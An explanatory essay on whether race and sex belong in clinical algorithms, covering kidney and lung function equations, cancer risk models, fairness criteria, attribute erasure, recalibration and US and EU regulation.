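Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. Earlier studies had found that Black participants had more creatinine, on average, than other participants with the same GFR. The standard 2009 equation, from the CKD-EPI research group, therefore multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients.

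In 2021 the group refitted the equation without race. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the new version as

eGFR = 142 × min(C/κ, 1)^α × max(C/κ, 1)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

C is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5, the 2009 equation gives 62 if he is Black and 54 if he isn't. The 2021 equation gives 56 either way. An estimate that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease, so the new equation changes the diagnosis only if the man is Black.

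Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared the estimates with measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. They also tested the 2009 equation without its multiplier, a quick fix that some hospitals had adopted. The table shows the median errors, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Difference |
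|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Removing race more than doubled the difference between the groups' errors, and refitting the equation only spread the error more evenly between them. An equation without race gives the same estimate to everyone of the same age, sex and creatinine level, even though average measured GFR among such people differs between the groups. When Inker and colleagues varied the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from 0 to 100%, the size of each group's error changed but the difference between the groups' errors did not.

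With every equation, at least 85% of the estimates in both groups fell within 30% of the measured value, which is adequate for many decisions. But small shifts in the estimates move many people across a threshold. The estimated number of US adults with chronic kidney disease fell from 29.6 million under the 2009 equation to 26.9 million under the 2021 one, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*. Inker and colleagues found that the new equation raised the estimated rate of the disease among Black adults and lowered it among others.

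A joint task force of two US kidney organisations recommended that every US laboratory adopt the new equation immediately, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. Supporters of the change argue that "Black" is a social category covering people with very different ancestry and health. A lower estimate can also bring earlier treatment to Black Americans, who develop kidney failure disproportionately often. But Inker and colleagues warn that some Black patients may receive a diagnosis they don't need, or lose access to treatments that are unsafe at a low GFR. Patients of other races may instead have a diagnosis missed or receive an unsafe treatment. *Cystatin C* reports that the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, without the separate values for Black patients.

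Much of this dispute is about creatinine rather than race. Cystatin C, a protein that also builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly, varies much less between racial groups at a given GFR. When Inker and colleagues combined it with creatinine and left out race, the estimates became more accurate and the errors more similar across groups. *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* reports that race-free estimates from creatinine stayed systematically wrong even after the researchers accounted for many other influences on creatinine, while estimates from cystatin C avoided the problem. In *Cystatin C–Based Equation to Estimate GFR*, Pottel, Björk and colleagues dropped sex as well as race, and their equation improved accuracy in groups from Europe, the United States and Africa. The main obstacle is that the cystatin C test costs more than the creatinine test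 and many places don't offer it.

### Repairing the kidney waiting list

In the United States, patients start building up time on the kidney transplant waiting list when their GFR falls to 20 or they begin dialysis. If a Black patient's estimate was 18 without the multiplier, the 2009 equation gave 21, so the patient did not start building up time.

The national transplant network has required race-neutral estimates of kidney function since July 2022. According to OPTN's *Waiting Time Modifications for Candidates Affected by Race Inclusive eGFR Calculations*, it also lets Black candidates who were already on the list claim the waiting time they would have had under such an estimate. Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy among 181,314 candidates. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* reports that 21,119 of them gained time between January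 2023 and June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. ConsultantLive's *Rewriting Race Based eGFR Equation Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates (confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). The study compared trends before and after the policy, so other changes in the same period may have contributed.

Many eligible patients still gained no waiting time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Only 109 gained time, and 104 lacked the old laboratory results they needed to claim it.

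Dropping race from the equation helped future patients, but to give back the time that earlier patients had lost, the network had to know which candidates were Black.

### Lung function

Spirometry, the basic test of lung function, measures how much air a person can blow out in total and in the first second. Doctors compare the result with the value predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The 2012 equations of the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) also used race, and predicted lower values for Black patients than for White ones. The 2022 replacement, GLI Global, is a weighted average of the older race-specific equations. As *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out, "race-neutral" therefore means only that the doctor no longer chooses an equation by race.

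Suppose the old equations predicted 3.5 litres for a Black man and 4.1 for a White man of the same age and height, and the new one predicts 3.9 for both. If the Black man blows 3.0 litres, his result drops from 86% of the predicted value to 77%. If the White man blows 3.2 litres, his result rises from 78% to 82%. When results below 80% count as impaired, switching to the new equation gives the Black man a diagnosis and removes the White man's.

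The new equations change test results substantially. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, they raised the number of Black people classed as having restriction (lungs that hold too little air) by nearly 40%. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports that fewer Black patients, and more White and Hispanic patients, had normal results under the new equations.

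A diagnosis can bring both benefits and losses. Full adoption of race-neutral lung-function results across the United States could raise disability payments to Black veterans by about $1.1 billion a year and reduce payments to White veterans by about $0.5 billion. It could also disqualify roughly 750,000 Black adults from firefighting, though few of them are likely to want the job. Surgeons who see race-neutral results are less likely to recommend removing a lung tumour from a Black patient, which might spare some patients dangerous complications but leave others without surgery that would have cured them.

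Kidney equations can be checked against measured GFR, but lung function equations have no similar measure of how much air a healthy person should be able to blow out. Researchers therefore test which lung equations better predict later illness. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites evidence that adjusting for race doesn't improve predictions of clinical events or complications after surgery. In large US and British datasets, the choice of equation changed the AUROC for outcomes such as breathing symptoms, new lung disease and death by at most about 0.01.

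AUROC can change this little even when millions of diagnoses change. Switching equations lowers most Black patients' results together, so it barely changes their ranking within the group but does change who falls below a fixed threshold. Among Black participants, the new equations generally identify more of the people who have or develop these problems, but they also produce more false positives.

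The strongest reason for dropping the race adjustment is that the "healthy" people behind the old equations may have included many with unnoticed lung damage, for example from polluted air. If Black participants had more of this damage, the adjustment treated it as normal. *Lung Function Trajectory* also cites evidence that the adjustment led doctors to underestimate the severity of chronic lung disease in Black patients and to miss emphysema. But genetic ancestry does contribute to differences in lung function, although race is a poor substitute for it. Some of the new diagnoses may therefore be wrong, though nobody yet knows how many.

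Part of the problem is that a single cutoff decides so much. According to Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race Based Lung Function Assessments*, the physicians who persuaded the American Medical Association to change its disability guide also warn against relying too much on cutoffs that seem objective.

### A race term and unreliable family histories

A race term can also help when a formula's other inputs are less reliable for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied ten-year predictions of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults, 69% of them Black. Most had enrolled at community health centres in the southeastern United States.

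Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often than White participants, but they reported a family history of it less often (5.9% against 8.4%) and more often said they didn't know their family history. A reported history predicted cancer only in White participants. Zink and colleagues fitted one model without race and another that included race and let the effect of family history differ between the groups. The table shows each model's odds of cancer, relative to a White participant with no reported history.

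| Model and participant | No reported history | Reported history |
|---|---|---|
| Without race, everyone | 1 | 1.26 |
| With race, White | 1 | 1.80 |
| With race, Black | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The model without race gives a reported history the same weight for everyone, which is too much for Black participants and too little for White ones. It also treats the absence of a history as equally strong evidence of lower risk in both groups.

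The race-blind model predicted too little cancer among Black participants and too much among White ones, and including race improved calibration for both. It also raised the share of Black participants in the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, which could give more of them access to screening. The ranking of patients barely improved, with AUROC rising from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 for White ones.

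Underreporting alone can't explain these results. If Black participants really had a family history as often as White participants reported one, about 3% of those with no reported history would have an unreported one. That would raise the group's odds by about 2%, but the model raised them by 38%. People who reported a history would also still have about 1.8 times the odds of those who didn't, but the model showed almost no difference. Zink and colleagues attribute the 38% to several causes, including unequal screening, access to care and environment. Their results held up when they added social factors to the model or coded family history differently, and they conclude that underreporting is an important contributor.

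The example is still a good argument against deleting race without checking the consequences, because the race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk, whatever produced the difference. Zink and colleagues add that a race term can make matters worse in other settings, for instance when the outcome the model learns to predict is recorded unfairly.

### Where removal makes sense

Jones and colleagues distinguish three aims that fairness research often mixes together. A team may want to equalise some rate between groups, to serve patients like those in the training data as accurately as possible, or to serve future patients whose data will lack a bias found in the training data. Zemel and colleagues designed attribute removal for the first aim. Later researchers often used it for the second, where it discards useful information whenever the attribute helps prediction.

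Under the third aim, removal can improve accuracy. If one group is ill more often in the training data only because of how a hospital recruited its patients, a network that learns this link will be less accurate elsewhere. A developer who relies on this argument has to show that the link won't hold where the network will be used, and an accuracy test at the original hospital can't show that. Petersen and colleagues write that invariant representations can help when a developer has images from a new setting but no diagnoses to retrain on. Such representations might also work better for demographic groups missing from the training data, though the researchers note that benchmarks seem to contradict this.

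A second argument for removing race is that it is a poor proxy for the real cause. That is true for both kidney and lung function, but deleting a proxy doesn't replace the information it carried. When researchers removed race from kidney estimates, the difference in errors between groups grew, and it shrank only when they added a better measurement. The argument is more persuasive for lung function, where the race term may have masked disease and seems to add nothing to predictions.

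Sometimes disclosure is itself the harm, as when hospitals share embeddings with outsiders. A patient whose records reveal a sensitive fact loses privacy even if every diagnosis is correct. Removal is then the right goal, and any loss of accuracy has to be weighed against the gain in privacy. But if a hospital has agreed to reveal a diagnosis, hiding what the diagnosis already implies gives the patient no extra privacy.

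Equal rates of positive decisions can also be a reasonable goal in themselves. Petersen and colleagues mention sharing scarce resources and ordering patients in a queue as examples. But this goal doesn't require an invariant representation, because an organisation can set the rates directly when it makes the decisions.

### What patients lose

When a disease is more common or looks different in one group, a doctor may want the model to use that difference. A patient with an ambiguous scan needs an accurate estimate of their risk, and giving another group positive results equally often doesn't help that patient. When the true rates differ between groups, equal rates of positive results force mistakes, as the bound on error rates shows.

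Equal error rates are closer to what patients need, but a developer can reach them by levelling down, which means making the model worse for the group it serves better. To prevent this, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group. If a classifier finds 90 of 100 ill men and 80 of 100 ill women, a minimum of 85 would require it to find at least five more of the women, and finding fewer of the men would not help meet that requirement.

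Setting a minimum rate doesn't by itself improve the test, though. A developer can find more ill women by lowering the threshold, but that also sends more healthy women for follow-up. Finding more ill women without more false alarms requires better images, labels or models.

Removing sensitive attributes also makes a model harder to correct. A hospital that doesn't record race can't tell whether its model misses Black patients more often than others, and it can't adjust the model for them. Fierce Healthcare's *Excluding race and ethnicity data makes algorithm bias worse* covers research that makes this argument. When patients haven't reported their race, analysts can estimate it from surname and address, but the estimates work better for comparing large groups than for making decisions about one person.

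This objection applies more to deleting records of race than to erasing race from a model's representations. A hospital can remove race from the model's embeddings and store it separately for audits. It could then still detect a gap between groups and adjust the final scores by group. But if the erasure also destroyed information about disease that the model needed for one group, adjusting the scores can't restore it.

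### Counterfactual and path-specific fairness

The invariant models that Petersen and colleagues describe, whose predictions would not change if only the patient's sex did, meet a standard called counterfactual fairness. The standard requires

score(x) = score(x′)

where x is the patient's image and x′ is the image the same patient would have had with the other sex. A causal model can in principle produce x′ in three steps. It works out the patient's individual characteristics from x, changes the sex, and recalculates everything that sex affects.

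Counterfactual fairness can require the information that erasure removes. Suppose healthy hearts average 12 cm across in women and 13.5 cm in men, and a woman's heart measures 14 cm. Her heart is 2 cm wider than the average for women, so her male counterpart's heart would measure 15.5 cm. A counterfactually fair model must give both images the same score. A model that uses only width fails because it scores the wider heart higher. It must also use sex or something closely tied to it, such as body size.

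Path-specific fairness blocks only some of the routes from sex to the score. Suppose women at one hospital more often get portable X-rays, which make the heart look larger. A developer might let sex affect the score through anatomy but not through the type of machine. To test this, the developer would change the machine to the one the patient would have had if they were the other sex, keep the anatomy the same, and check that the score doesn't change.

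To apply path-specific fairness, a developer usually needs a complete and correct diagram of how sex affects the image, and a measurement of every variable in the diagram. An unmeasured variable that affects both the image and the diagnosis can invalidate the result. In 2023 Petersen and colleagues knew of no work that had applied path-specific fairness to medical images.

For race, even the question is unclear, because changing a patient's race might mean changing ancestry, skin colour, neighbourhood, insurance or all of these, and each choice gives a different image. Someone has to decide which of these are part of race and which are only correlated with it. Karvonen and Marks avoided most of this difficulty in their hiring experiments because they only had to change the name on a CV and leave the qualifications the same.

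### Other remedies

The best remedy is often to measure the cause that the attribute stands in for, as the cystatin C blood test does for kidney function. This requires knowing the cause and being able to afford the test. It may not remove all differences between groups, but any that remain no longer depend on a social category.

If the link comes from how a hospital takes its images, the developer can correct that step, as Lotter did for chest X-rays. To do this, the developer needs settings such as the patient's position and the type of machine, either recorded by the hospital or recovered from the images. The correction doesn't remove signs of race or sex that come from anatomy, so it does little for privacy.

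When the concern is privacy, removing the attribute separately within each diagnosis, as task-conditional LEACE does, preserves more information about the task. This method needs enough patients with each combination of diagnosis and attribute. It prevents only linear classifiers from recovering the attribute, so the hospital also needs access rules.

A hospital can also leave the representation unchanged and recalibrate the scores by group. Suppose a model gives a group of Black patients a 20% risk of a disease, and 30% of them turn out to have it. Their odds are 0.43 instead of the predicted 0.25, so the hospital could multiply the predicted odds for all Black patients by 1.71. A predicted risk of 50% would then become 63%. One multiplier is enough only if the predicted odds are off by the same factor at every level of risk, so the hospital has to check several levels.

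Recalibration doesn't change how the model ranks patients within each group, so it can't make the model better at telling ill Black patients from healthy ones. Separate thresholds have the same limit. They can bring error rates closer together, but only by exchanging missed cases for false alarms. Both methods need the patient's group at the time of diagnosis and enough past cases to estimate the correction. They also force people into broad categories. Petersen and colleagues hope a network could instead learn physical features that lie on a continuous scale, which might serve mixed-race and nonbinary patients better. They admit that this is idealised.

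Collecting better data helps most when the existing data are wrong or sparse. Petersen and colleagues recommend balanced training data, targeted collection for groups for which a model performs poorly, and checks for biased labels. In Zink and colleagues' example, the natural remedy for poor family histories is to take better ones. Adding more patients does not always help. In the kidney equations, no mix of Black and other participants could close the gap, because it came from a missing measurement.

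The table matches common situations to a suitable target.

| Aim | How the attribute relates to the task | Fitting target |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate diagnosis | Real differences in how common a disease is or how it looks | Keep the information and check errors and calibration in each group |
| Accurate diagnosis | The attribute stands for an unmeasured cause | Measure the cause |
| Accurate diagnosis | Records or labels are worse for one group | Improve them, and consider a group term or recalibration until then |
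| Reliability at other hospitals | The link comes from machines, treatment or patient selection | Remove that cue or rebalance the training data |
| Privacy of shared embeddings | Any link | Erase what the diagnosis doesn't reveal, and restrict access |
| Equal treatment of equivalent cases | The attribute is irrelevant to the decision | Give matched cases the same answer |
| Equal shares of a scarce resource | Any link | Set the shares when making the decisions |

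Several of these targets can apply to one attribute at once. A chest X-ray model might need information about sex to judge heart size. It might also need a correction for portable machines, and protection for its embeddings if the hospital shares them.

### US and EU rules

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule on patient care decision tools under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It gave federally funded health organisations until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The rule as issued did not ban such inputs.

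The EU AI Act, also from 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that needs outside certification. Developers of such AI will have to check their data for biases that could endanger health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps against them. When no other data will do, the Act lets them use data on race for this purpose under strict safeguards. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Neither the US rule nor the EU Act requires developers to make race or sex unreadable in a model's representation, and both will be easier to comply with if organisations know which groups their patients belong to.
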